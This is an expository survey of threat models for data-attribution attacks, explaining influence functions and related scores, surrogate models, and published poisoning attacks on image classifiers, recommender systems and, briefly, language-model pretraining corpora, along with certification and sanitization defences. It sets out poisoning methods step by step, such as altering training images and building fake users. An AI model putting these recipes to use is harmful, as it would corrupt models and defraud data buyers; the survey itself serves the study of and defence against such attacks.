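# Threat models for data-attribution attacks: what an attacker must know

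## What attribution scores measure and what an attacker may know

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to what a machine-learning model does. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning as a way to explain predictions. The paper traced single predictions back to the training examples most responsible for them, and used the same estimates to find errors in datasets. The uses have since spread, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists training data selection, fact tracing, attack and defence, and an emerging data economy in which developers would pay data owners according to contribution. The last two uses give people a reason to misuse the estimates. An attacker can use them to decide which training data to alter, or can manipulate them to collect credit or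 money. The attacker's success depends largely on what the attacker knows about the model and its data.

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple regression has a few, and a large language model has billions. The architecture is the form of the function, such as how many layers a neural network has and how they connect. A training algorithm sets the parameters using training examples, each of which usually pairs an input with a right answer, such as a photograph with the label "dog". The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one example. The algorithm reduces the average loss using the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Changing the parameters by a small step in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the loss.

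Contribution must also be defined relative to some quantity, usually the loss on a validation set, which is a collection of examples used to evaluate the finished model. Each example in this set is called a test point.

### The influence function

The most direct way to measure a training example's contribution is to delete it, retrain the model and see how the loss on the test point changes. This method, called leave-one-out attribution, is impractical for large models because scoring every example in a dataset of a million would take a million training runs. The influence function uses calculus to estimate the change in loss without retraining.

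Koh and Liang's derivation starts by giving a training example z a little extra weight ε in the average that training minimises. The best parameters shift in response. For small ε the shift is ε times −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), where L is the loss, θ stands for the trained parameters, ∇ is the gradient with respect to them, and H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives. The shift in turn changes the loss on a test point v, at a rate that the gradient of that loss supplies. Multiplying the two gives the influence of z on v:

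I(z, v) = −∇L(v, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The influence score I is the negative product of the test-loss gradient, the inverse Hessian, and the training-loss gradient. Deleting one of n training examples is equivalent to changing its weight by −1/n, so −I/n approximates the change in test loss from retraining without that example.

The factor on the right, the training-loss gradient, is the candidate example's pull on the parameters. It tends to be small for an example the model already fits and large for one the model gets badly wrong. Computing it requires the candidate example, the architecture with its loss function, and the parameter values at which to take the derivative. Attackers who write or sell the example have at least the first of these.

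The test-loss gradient, on the left, points in the direction that increases the loss on the test point fastest. Computing it requires the same architecture and parameters, plus the test point. Any measurement that varies smoothly with the parameters can replace the loss, such as the probability that a language model completes a query in a certain way. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) replace the loss in this way to target a behaviour they choose. An attacker who does the same doesn't have to guess a hidden validation set.

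The inverse Hessian sits between the two gradients in the formula. The Hessian is the average of the loss's second derivatives over all training examples, so it measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the training example's gradient by the inverse Hessian converts it into a change in the parameters. The same gradient produces a smaller change in directions where the loss curves more sharply, because moving the parameters that way would raise the loss on the other training examples more. An exact calculation therefore requires the whole training set as well as the architecture and parameters.

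The Hessian also takes a lot of computation. With p parameters it has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out and estimate its effect from randomly drawn training examples. On a set of 55,000 handwritten digits, ten repeats of 5,000 draws gave accurate scores, and a single repeat, though noisier, still identified the most influential examples. This shortcut helps an attacker without the training set, because the Hessian is an average that can be estimated from a fair sample of the same distribution. But the attacker still needs parameters at which to evaluate it. An attacker who cannot obtain the target model's parameters must train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target, and compute every factor in the formula at the surrogate's parameters.

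Even with full knowledge, an attacker can compute only an approximation. The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point) and that training has reached that point. Koh and Liang checked the formula on a logistic regression, a simple classifier that meets these conditions. For the 500 training examples with the largest scores, the predicted changes closely matched those from actual retraining. Deep networks do not meet these conditions, and Deng and colleagues collect evidence that their scores are sensitive to model size and training settings and approximate something other than leave-one-out. Rosser and colleagues base an attack on influence functions but describe them as often inaccurate for modern networks, and they use a variant with a better-behaved substitute for the Hessian.

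With the formula above, a negative score marks a helpful example, because more weight on it lowers the test loss, and a positive score marks a harmful one. The numbers that follow use this convention, but other papers do not all do so. Deng and colleagues write the effect of removal, which has no minus sign, so a positive score means that deleting the example raises the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also reverses the sign, giving positive scores to examples whose removal would lower the model's confidence. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, keep the minus sign but treat the highest scores as the most valuable. Taken literally, their formula ranks the most harmful examples first. An attack that only has to move an example up a list can still work despite this inconsistency,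 but a reader who compares scores across papers has to check which sign each paper gives to helpful examples.

### Other attribution methods

Grad-Dot is the dot product of the training-loss gradient and the test-loss gradient, which is the influence function without the Hessian or the minus sign. A positive value means that the two examples push the parameters in similar directions. Computing it requires the architecture, the parameters and the two examples, but not the rest of the training set, so it takes little compute for a developer and is convenient for an attacker. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a related method, TracIn, as adding up these dot products over the steps of training. TracIn therefore requires a record of the model's parameters during training.

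*TRAK* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that is closer to the full influence function. It treats the trained model as approximately linear around its parameters, computes a gradient for every training example, and shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. The shortened gradients go into a formula much like the one above, whose matrix is now small enough to invert directly. TRAK then averages over several trained models, because two training runs on the same data do not end at the same parameters. An earlier method, datamodels, instead retrains many models on random subsets and fits a regression that predicts the output from which examples were present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that TRAK reaches comparable quality with much less computation. A positive TRAK score marks a helpful example.

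Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For data, if we add training examples one at a time and train a model after each addition, an example's Shapley value is the improvement in validation performance when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. Leave-one-out measures only the improvement when the example is added last. Shapley values add up to the performance of the model trained on all the data, which is useful for dividing a fixed sum among contributors. Computing them exactly requires a model for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the data, so practical methods use sampling. The definition requires the training algorithm, the validation set and the other contributors' data, but no gradients.

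### Attacks that use the scores and attacks on the scores

In one family of attacks, the attacker uses attribution scores for data poisoning, which means altering or adding training data to change what the trained model does. The scores help the attacker find where a small alteration will have a large effect. Koh and Liang used influence functions this way on training images, and Rosser and colleagues apply the idea to documents in a pretraining corpus. The attack succeeds if the model behaves as the attacker wanted after training on the altered data, even if the model's developer never ran an attribution method.

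In the other family, the attacker wants to change the scores, which somebody else usually computes. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a data seller who slightly changes examples so that more of them land among the highest-scoring ones, which the developer pays for. In Yadav and colleagues' work, the attacker is the party that trains the model and calculates the scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who takes part in federated training, where several institutions train a shared model by sending updates to a server without sharing their raw data. These attackers want a better rank or a larger payment, and a visible change in the model would only draw attention. Gao and colleagues therefore formally require that the attack change the model's final accuracy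 by no more than a small tolerance.

The families share tools. One of the two attacks by Wang and colleagues aims to change attribution scores and also uses them as a guide. It trains surrogate models, computes attribution scores on them, and follows the gradient of those scores to decide how to alter each image. The families differ in what the attacker wants to change, and this affects what the attacker must know. A poisoner chooses which behaviour to measure and how to measure it, while someone who wants a better score has to deal with a validation set and a method that another party chose.

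### What there is to know

Research on attacks against machine learning has long divided the attacker's knowledge into components. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) lists four: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with its objective, and the learned parameters. *Wild Patterns* (2017) lists the same four. With data attribution, there are six, because the attacker may also know the validation set and the scoring method.

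1. Training data. Without the exact examples, an attacker may hold auxiliary data from the same or a similar distribution.
2. Features, meaning the form in which examples reach the model. For images these are simply the pixels, and Demontis and colleagues let even their least informed attacker know them. They are harder to guess where a company first converts raw records into measurements of its own.
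3. Architecture and training algorithm, including the loss. An attacker needs these to write down the gradients and to train a faithful surrogate.
4. Parameters. A surrogate's parameters can replace them, at a cost in accuracy that varies a great deal.
5. Validation set. A seller may have to make do with a fresh sample from the same distribution.
6. Attribution method. Gao and colleagues assume that a participant can work out the general type, because operators often document it publicly or because repeated observation gives it away. Failing that, an attacker can optimise for a simple method such as Grad-Dot and hope that the real one ranks examples similarly.

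White-box access covers the architecture, the parameters and, in its strongest form, the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as full knowledge of the system and justifies assuming it as a worst-case test. Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to the model and see its outputs, which supplies none of the six items directly. Grey-box access is everything in between, typically knowledge of the training algorithm and the data distribution but not the parameters. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, also counts an attacker who has only a subset of the training data as grey-box. None of these labels specifies whether the attacker knows the validation set or the attribution method, so a threat model has to state both separately.

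Papers define "grey-box" and "black-box" differently. *PACOL* (2023), a study of poisoning against models that learn a series of tasks, gives its grey-box and black-box attackers the same auxiliary data and lets both train a surrogate. They differ only in whether they know the architecture. Demontis and colleagues call an attacker with a surrogate and no queries black-box, while *Wild Patterns* calls a surrogate-trained attack grey-box and reserves black-box for attackers who query the system.

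| Source | Grey-box attacker has | Black-box attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | any partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters | little or no knowledge, perhaps queries |
| *Wild Patterns* | features, kind of algorithm, surrogate data | queries, with some idea of the features and data |
| Demontis and colleagues | (label not used) | features and surrogate data, no queries |
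| *PACOL* | architecture and auxiliary data | auxiliary data |
| Wang and colleagues | data distribution and training algorithm | queries |

The labels also don't rank attackers by how much they have. In Wang and colleagues' study, the grey-box and black-box attackers have different resources, and the grey-box attacker doesn't need the queries that the black-box attacker depends on. A participant in federated training is even harder to label, because it receives the current parameters from the server every round (white-box on item 4) but cannot see the other participants' data (almost no knowledge on item 1). *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) handles such cases better by naming what the attacker lacks. An attacker with "surrogate data" knows the algorithm but lacks the training set, and one with a "surrogate learner" has the training set,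 perhaps because it is public, but lacks the algorithm. Going through the six items is more useful than reading the label for judging whether an attack is realistic.

### What an attacker may change

Knowledge is one thing and capability another. An outside auditor may see every parameter and be unable to alter anything, while a seller of photographs changes training data every day without knowing what model they feed. NIST lists capabilities apart from knowledge: control over training data, over the model, over test inputs, over labels and over source code, and the ability to submit queries. (The last sits awkwardly on the border, since a query changes nothing and is a way of learning something.)

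Attacks on attribution scores differ widely in what they let the attacker change, separately from what they assume it knows. Yadav and colleagues hold the training data fixed and let the attacker change the model's parameters, within a set distance of those of the honestly trained model. Wang and colleagues consider a data seller who cannot tamper with the model and may make only small changes to real examples, because they expect a developer to notice cruder ones. In most of their image experiments, the seller supplies 100 of the 11,000 examples. The participant that Gao and colleagues describe may add a few synthetic examples to its own local training, but cannot interfere with the server or with other participants. In work on poisoning, Rosser and colleagues let the attacker edit only 100 to 200 documents and assume it has no control over the order in which the model sees them or over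 later training. A strict limit on what the attacker knows can obscure a generous assumption about what it may change, and vice versa, so a claim that an attack needs "only" a surrogate is hard to assess without knowing how much data the attacker may rewrite.

### A worked example with a surrogate

A model with one parameter is enough to show what a surrogate can get wrong. Let the model be a single number θ that tries to lie close to all the training data, with loss ½(θ − z)² on an example z. The value with the lowest average loss is the mean, so for the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 the fit is 4. The gradient on an example is θ − z. The second derivative is 1 whatever the example, so the Hessian is 1 and drops out. For a test point at 5,

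I(z, 5) = −(θ − 5)(θ − z)

At the fit of 4, the test-loss gradient is −1 and the training-loss gradient of the point 10 is −6, so that point's influence is −(−1)(−6) = −6. The negative score means the point is helpful, because more weight on 10 moves the fit up from 4 towards 5. More weight on any of the other three points lowers the fit, so their scores are positive.

Retraining without the point 10 shows that the influence formula predicts the right direction but underestimates the size of the change. The mean falls to 2, and the test loss rises from 0.5 to 4.5, an increase of 4, while the formula predicts 6/4, or 1.5. The formula is a first-order estimate, which is inaccurate here because removing a quarter of the data is not a small change. Leave-one-out still puts all four points in the same order as the influence function does.

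Suppose an attacker cannot see the fit and trains a surrogate on auxiliary data. If those data are 2, 3 and 4, the surrogate's fit is 3 and the point 10 scores −(−2)(−7) = −14, which has the right sign but more than double the true magnitude. If they are 4, 5 and 9, the fit is 6 and the same point scores −(1)(−4) = +4, which has the wrong sign.

| Training point | Score on target (fit 4) | Score on surrogate (fit 3) | Score on surrogate (fit 6) |
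|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +4 | −5 |
| 2 | +2 | +2 | −4 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | −3 |
| 10 | −6 | −14 | +4 |

The target's order, from most helpful to most harmful, is 10, 3, 2, 1. The surrogate at 3 reproduces it exactly, and its inflated scores don't matter to an attacker who only has to pick the right example or whose buyer pays by rank. The surrogate at 6 reverses the order to 1, 2, 3, 10. An attacker who trusted it and deleted the "most helpful" example to worsen the model's performance at 5 would delete the 1. The remaining points have a mean of 5, so the test loss would drop to zero.

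A surrogate's distance from the target is a poor guide to whether it will rank the points correctly. The order of the four scores depends only on whether the fit lies below or above the test point, so every surrogate below 5 ranks the points correctly and every surrogate above 5 reverses them. A surrogate at 0 would keep the order even though it is twice as far from the target as the one at 6. It would, however, give the points 1, 2 and 3 the wrong sign. With many parameters, a surrogate is no longer simply above or below the test point. The nearest equivalent is the angle between the surrogate's gradients and the target's, which Demontis and colleagues found to affect how well attacks transfer.

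## Full access: altering training images with influence scores

An attacker who has the target model doesn't need a surrogate. Koh and Liang assumed this access in 2017 when they used influence functions to alter training photographs. The changes were invisible to the eye, but the classifier trained on the altered photographs mislabelled test photographs that the attacker had chosen. As far as Koh and Liang knew, this was the first such attack on an otherwise highly accurate neural network.

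### From reweighting an example to altering it

The influence function estimates what happens when a training example gets more weight. Altering an example amounts to two changes of weight, because the original loses its weight and the altered version gains it. Let z be a photograph x with its label y, let δ be a change to the pixels, and let z′ be the altered photograph x + δ with the same label. Moving a small weight ε from z to z′ shifts the best parameters by ε times

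−H⁻¹[∇L(z′, θ) − ∇L(z, θ)]

This is the effect of adding weight to the altered photograph minus the effect of adding it to the original. Each of the n training examples has a weight of 1/n, so setting ε to 1/n replaces the original completely. The formula requires only ε to be small, so it also covers changes that cannot be made gradually, such as replacing a word or a label. Koh and Liang pointed this out but tested only images, and Rosser and colleagues later attacked text in *Infusion*.

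Pixels can change gradually, which allows one more step. For a small δ, the difference in brackets is roughly [∇ₓ∇L(z, θ)]δ, where ∇ₓ∇L is a matrix of the rates at which the training-loss gradient changes as each pixel changes. Multiplying by the test-loss gradient, as before, gives

P(z, v) = −∇L(v, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ)

P has one entry for each pixel value, and the loss on the test photograph v changes by about P·δ/n. Raising a pixel value increases this loss if its entry is positive, and lowering the value increases the loss if the entry is negative.

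In the one-parameter model with data 1, 2, 3 and 10 and a test point at 5, the training-loss gradient θ − z falls by 1 for each unit added to z. P is therefore θ − 5, or −1 at the fit of 4. Moving the point at 10 to 9 should raise the test loss by 1/4. Refitting gives a mean of 3.75 and raises the test loss by 0.28. The estimate is much closer than it was for deleting the point because the change is smaller.

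### The attack on the dog and fish classifier

Koh and Liang took Inception v3, an image-recognition network that others had already trained, and adapted it to tell dogs from fish. They froze every layer except the last. A frozen layer keeps its parameters, so the network turned each photograph into a fixed list of numbers, its features, and training adjusted only the final layer that classifies those features. The training set had 900 photographs of each animal. For each test photograph, the attack repeated four steps 100 times:

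1. Compute P for the training photograph at the current parameters.
2. Move every pixel value by a fixed step, up or down according to the sign of its entry in P.
3. Pull back any value that has moved too far, so that the photograph keeps the same 8-bit representation as the original.
4. Retrain the last layer on the altered training set.

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. The altered photograph rounds to the same levels as the original, so nobody can see the difference, but saving it as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the attack. The attacker therefore has to supply pixel values at a higher precision, which someone who only uploads photographs usually cannot do.

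Before the attack, the model classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. Koh and Liang attacked each of those 591 predictions separately, using a different altered training set for each. Altering one of the 1,800 training photographs flipped 335 of the predictions (57%), altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. They also tried to attack several targets together by altering one training photograph to raise the average loss over 30 pictures of Koh's dog, and the model got 16 of those pictures wrong.

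The training photograph in that attack showed both a dog and a fish. The model was only 77% confident in the photograph's label, compared with 90% for the next least certain example. Ambiguous or mislabelled images are good targets because the model fits them badly, which gives them a large influence. An attacker with the whole training set can search for such images, but a contributor who can alter only their own photographs may not have any.

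The changes were easier to detect in the features than in the pixels. The altered photographs moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training photograph and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about that average distance when measured in the last layer's features. A defender who inspects features might therefore notice the attack.

### What the attacker had to know

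This attacker used five of the six things an attacker may know. The attack needed all 1,800 training photographs, both to compute the Hessian and to retrain in every round. It needed the frozen network to compute the features and to trace each pixel's effect through the layers. It also needed the training settings, the last layer's parameters and the exact test photograph. The sixth item, the attribution method used by someone else, didn't matter because nobody else was computing scores.

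An attacker who has the training photographs, the frozen network and the training settings can retrain the last layer and get the same parameters, because training only that layer is a problem with a single best solution. The frozen network came from a public software library and the attacker chooses the test photograph, so only the training photographs and settings are secret. Recovering the parameters would have been harder if the developer had trained every layer.

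Freezing the layers also made the influence estimate more accurate, because training one layer on fixed features is equivalent to logistic regression, which meets the formula's conditions. Koh and Liang also tested the formula on a small network in which they trained every layer, and the predicted and actual effects of removing examples had a correlation of 0.86. That is a good result for a case the theory doesn't cover, but the network had only 2,616 parameters and they had to adjust the Hessian before using it.

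The small training set also helped, because each photograph carried 1/1,800 of the total weight. In a set a thousand times larger, the same alteration would move the parameters roughly a thousand times less, so Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder as the training set grows. A small set if anything makes a first-order estimate less accurate, because each example matters more, but retraining on it takes little compute. The attack could therefore recompute P at the true parameters after every step, and each estimate only had to be good enough for the next small move.

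### Why certificates need a worst case

A successful attack proves that an attacker can do at least that much damage. A defender would rather know that no attacker can do more than a certain amount, and a proof of this is called a certificate of robustness. It puts an upper limit on

max J(M(D′)) over all D′ in T(D)

where D is the original training set, T(D) contains every altered version the attacker could produce, M is the training procedure and J measures the damage. The attacker's knowledge doesn't appear in this expression. An ignorant attacker also ends up submitting some D′ from T(D), so the maximum covers that attacker too. Assuming full knowledge here just means not relying on the attacker's ignorance. What the attacker may change still matters a great deal, because it determines the size of T(D).

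*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) computes this maximum exactly for small models. It writes the whole process as one optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker altered each training example, equations that reproduce every training step, and further equations that evaluate the finished model. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack. The solver also calculates an upper bound that no attack can exceed, and the certificate is exact when the best attack found reaches that bound.

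The attacker knows the training data, the architecture, the training settings, the order of the examples and the parameters at every step. The certificate holds for only one set of starting parameters and one order of examples, so a defender who retrains with a different random seed needs a new certificate.

The experiments use tiny models, each a single linear layer with at most ten input features and between 80 and 320 training examples. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, with an hour of computing per problem, the solver could prove an attack optimal only when the attacker flipped five labels or fewer. With more flipped labels, it still produced a valid upper bound, but not an exact one. Earlier methods that use looser approximations could guarantee only that accuracy in these experiments would be at least 0%, which is true of any model. Even retraining a single layer on 1,800 photographs,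 as Koh and Liang did, is a larger problem than any that Sosnin and colleagues solved.

Restricting the attacker to flipping labels makes larger problems manageable. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and takes a majority vote. One flipped label can therefore affect only one model. Earlier certificates treat the models as black boxes, so they have to assume that a single flip is enough to change a model's vote. Suppose eleven models vote 9 to 2 between two classes. Three flips could bring the vote to 6 to 5, and a fourth could reverse it, so the certificate guarantees the result against up to three flips. If analysing each model shows that changing its vote takes at least four flips, reversing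 the result takes at least sixteen, and the guarantee rises to fifteen.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, an ensemble of ten models certified in this way withstood up to 26.5% more flips at the median than an ensemble of 1,000. These results are for infinitely wide networks, an idealisation that makes the calculation tractable. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call their method "white-box", but the term refers to the certifier's knowledge of the models, not the attacker's. Both the old and new certificates assume a worst-case attacker.

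### When the attacker also knows the defence

Defenders often use data sanitization, which discards training examples that look anomalous before the model is trained. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang found that common filters stopped every existing attack they tried. Those attacks were not designed to evade filters, so the paper introduces three that are.

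Five filters were tested. Two discard examples that lie too far from the centre of their class, one measuring distance in all directions and the other only along the line between the two classes. The other three discard, respectively, examples far from their nearest neighbours, examples that the model fits badly, and examples that depart from the main patterns of variation in the data. The attacker knows the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. It also knows what filters exist but not which one the defender will use, so it tries to get past all of them. It may add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, while the defender discards 5% of each class.

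One of the attacks follows the same gradient as Koh and Liang's attack on photographs. After each step, it pulls the poisoned example back into the region that the distance filters accept, whereas the earlier attack pulled the photograph back to its 8-bit original. The attacker therefore uses knowledge of the defence to limit where the poisoned examples can go. To get past the other filters, the attacker puts the poisoned examples close together, so that each has near neighbours and the model is more likely to fit them.

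With the filters in place, the attacks raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on spam emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The influence-based attack was somewhat weaker and much slower than the other two. On the emails, it took 286 minutes to reach 17% error, while one of the others took 27 seconds. The faster attack chooses bad parameters for the defender's model, then looks for data that would produce them.

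Koh, Steinhardt and Liang also tested attackers who knew less. When the attacker couldn't see the test set and used the training data instead, the error caused by the influence-based attack on the emails fell from 18.3% to 10.9%. The error caused by the most robust of the three attacks fell only from 23.7% to 19.0%. When the attacker assumed the wrong loss function, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the filter that discards badly fitted examples greatly reduced the damage. That filter depends on the model the defender trains, so an attacker has to predict the model well to evade it.

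Upper limits on the average error also exist for filtered data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived approximate ones for defenders who remove outliers before training. The limits were encouraging for the dog and fish photographs, and later attacks did less damage there than on the emails and reviews. Koh and Liang had flipped almost any single prediction on the same photographs, but the defender had no filter. A limit on the average error gives little protection against an attacker who, like theirs, wants one particular error.

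### Whether anyone has this much access

Many of these assumptions are generous to the attacker. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports a survey of 271 AI practitioners, in which access to training data and models was often more limited than researchers assume. All six attack settings in the survey do occur in practice, so the paper's criticism concerns how common such access is. Koh and Liang's attacker needs a complete copy of the training set and a way to submit pixel values that an ordinary image file cannot hold. Few outsiders have both, so the 57% success rate is weak evidence of what an outsider could achieve.

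The usual reply is that a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang accept that a real attacker may lack some of the information they grant, but they want defences that would hold if the attacker had it. That information can leak, and insiders at a training service may have it from the start. A company can change a leaked password in minutes, but it might have to collect its data again to replace a leaked training set, and it may never learn of the leak. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also cite several lines of work in which defences based on rules of thumb failed once attackers adapted to them.

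An attacker can have some of this information without getting it from the defender. For example, an attacker who wants a fake-news detector to approve a particular website knows exactly which pages will serve as the test set, even though the defender does not.

This is a good reason to design defences against a fully informed attacker, but such an attacker's success rate is not a reliable forecast. An attack can lose much of its effect when the attacker lacks a single piece of knowledge, as the influence-based attack did without the test set.

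## Partial data and substitute models: recommender systems and a commercial training service

Recommender systems predict what a user will like from the ratings that users have already given. They suit a less informed attacker because much of this training data is public, even though the company keeps the model private. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, point out that an attacker can use a crawler to collect ratings from sites such as Amazon and Yelp. Anyone who opens an account can also add ratings.

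### Building fake users

*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) describes an attack that promotes one chosen item. The system under attack uses matrix factorization. Training gives each user and each item a list of numbers, all of the same length. The model predicts a user's rating of an item by multiplying the matching entries of their two lists and adding the results. It recommends the ten items with the highest predicted ratings among those the user hasn't rated. Fang and colleagues measure success by the hit ratio, the fraction of real users whose ten recommendations include the promoted item.

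The attacker leaves existing ratings alone and adds fake users. Each one rates the promoted item and up to 20 others, called filler items. The fillers shape the fake user's own list of numbers, and so determine which real users the promoted item moves towards. The attack works as follows:

1. Find the 400 real users with the most influence on predictions for the promoted item.
2. Treat a fake user's ratings as continuous numbers, and use gradients to find the ratings that would best lift the promoted item into the top ten of those 400 users.
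3. Keep the 20 items with the largest resulting numbers as fillers.
4. Give the promoted item the maximum rating. Draw each filler's rating at random around the average that real users gave it, so that the account looks ordinary.
5. Add the fake user to the data and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next one.

The influence function enters only in step 1. For every rating that a user k gave to an item j, it estimates how removing that rating would change the rating r that the model predicts another user o would give the promoted item t:

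(1/m) ∇r(o, t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(k, j)

Here m is the number of ratings in the data. This is the usual influence formula with a predicted rating in place of the test loss, and with the sign for removing a rating. The total influence of k is the sum of the absolute values over every user o and all of k's ratings. The attacker uses these scores to choose which users to aim the attack at, and designs the fake ratings in a separate calculation.

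An attacker with full knowledge of the system raised the hit ratio from 0.15% to 22.6% by adding about 58 fake users to Yelp data with 11,534 users. Choosing the 400 users at random instead of by influence gave 16.5%, and optimising over all real users gave 23.0%. On a set of Amazon music ratings, the influence-based choice did better than using all users, with 15.2% against 13.6%. Choosing users by influence is clearly better than choosing them at random, but most of the attack's effect comes from its other steps.

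A company that knew the attack could reduce its effect. Fang and colleagues trained a detector on fake users of this kind and removed the accounts it flagged, which cut the hit ratio from 22.6% to 4.7%. This defense worked less well against larger attacks. When the number of fake users was 3% of the number of real ones, the hit ratio fell only from 54% to 40%.

### Fewer ratings and an unknown algorithm

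Fang and colleagues then let the attacker see only some of the ratings and hid the value of d. The visible part grew outward from the promoted item, starting with the users who had rated it, then the other items those users had rated, and so on. The attacker used only this part to pick the influential users and build the fake ones. The attack weakened as the visible part shrank, but it still beat the strongest earlier attack under the same restriction. A wrong guess for d made little difference.

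This way of choosing the visible ratings favours the attacker, since the ratings closest to the promoted item probably matter most to predictions about that item. It is still fairly realistic, because a crawler that started from the item's page would collect ratings in much the same order.

The attacker still knew that the system used matrix factorization, and Fang and colleagues never tested one who didn't. They extended the method to a recommender based on random walks through a graph of users and items, but had to derive a new influence formula for it. Huang and colleagues left the matrix-factorization attack out of their comparison on a neural recommender because it would also have required deriving an influence function for that network.

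An attacker who doesn't know the target algorithm can compute influence on several substitute models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, assume an attacker who sees every user's full history but doesn't know the model or its parameters. The attacker trains several standard recommenders on those histories and combines their rankings by a weighted vote. A program then learns by trial and error which sequences of purchases the fake accounts should make. Its reward is an influence-function estimate of how much a sequence would raise the promoted items' scores.

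On Amazon beauty products, the attacker added fake accounts equal to 3% of the real ones, and one of the target recommenders showed the promoted items to 5.5% of the users the attacker wanted to reach. The display rate was on average more than eight times that of the best simple attack. It is less clear whether the attacker was working without knowledge of the target's algorithm. Zhang and colleagues call the design "leave-one-out", which suggests that they kept the target's algorithm out of the surrogates, but they also describe the surrogates as a combination of all the methods. If the target's algorithm was among them, the attacker only needed to include it in a list of guesses.

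Huang and colleagues used a neural surrogate directly instead of the influence function. They trained it to behave as if the attack had already succeeded, then chose as fillers the items it predicted a fake user would like. On a set of a million film ratings, an attacker who saw 30% of them reached a hit ratio of 0.92%, compared with 0.99% for one who saw them all and 0.17% with no attack. On a smaller film dataset, not knowing the network's structure barely lowered the hit ratio (1.50% against 1.51%), but the target differed from the surrogate only in its number of layers. These results are good evidence that an attacker can do without most of the ratings, but much weaker evidence that the attack works against an unfamiliar algorithm.

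An attacker who can query the target recommender can also train the surrogate to reproduce the target's outputs as closely as possible. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes such attacks.

### Gradient matching

Image classifiers raise a different difficulty, because the attacker cannot know what parameters training will produce. Koh and Liang avoided it by freezing every layer but the last. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) attacks networks that the victim trains from scratch. The attacker knows the architecture and has the clean training set, but doesn't know the random starting parameters, the order of the images, or the random crops and flips that the victim applies to them. The attacker wants the trained model to assign one particular photograph, the target image, to a class of the attacker's choice, and may slightly change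 a small share of the training images but not their labels.

The obvious way to do this would be to add the target image to the training set with the wrong label. Training would then push the parameters in the direction that makes the model accept that label. A person checking the data would notice such an image, so the attacker instead alters other images until they push the parameters the same way. Let g be the loss gradient of the target image with the wrong label, and let q be the sum of the loss gradients of the altered images. The attacker minimises

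1 − (g · q) / (‖g‖ ‖q‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The attacker computes both gradients on a trained surrogate whose parameters stay fixed. The attack starts with images from the class the attacker wants the target assigned to. It then takes 250 small steps in pixel space, pulling back any pixel that has changed too much. It repeats this from eight random starts and keeps the best result.

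Gradient matching is closely related to the influence function. The influence of the altered images on the attacker's loss is −gᵀH⁻¹q, and the attacker wants to make this as negative as possible. Leaving out the inverse Hessian gives −g · q, which is Grad-Dot with a minus sign. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients gives the negative cosine.

The simplification can change which image looks best. Suppose a model has two parameters, the loss curves four times as sharply along the second as along the first (so the Hessian has 1 and 4 on its diagonal), and g is (1, 1). Compare an image whose gradient is (3, 0) with one whose gradient is (0, 4):

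| Measure | Image with gradient (3, 0) | Image with gradient (0, 4) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | −3 | −1 | (3, 0) |
| Grad-Dot | 3 | 4 | (0, 4) |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 | neither |

In exchange, once the surrogate exists, the attacker needs no training data except the images to be altered.

The attack aligns the gradients at one set of parameters, but the victim's parameters change throughout training. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step the victim takes also lowers the attacker's loss. The attack doesn't guarantee that the gradients stay aligned, but when the researchers trained a network on altered images, the average alignment stayed positive from start to finish.

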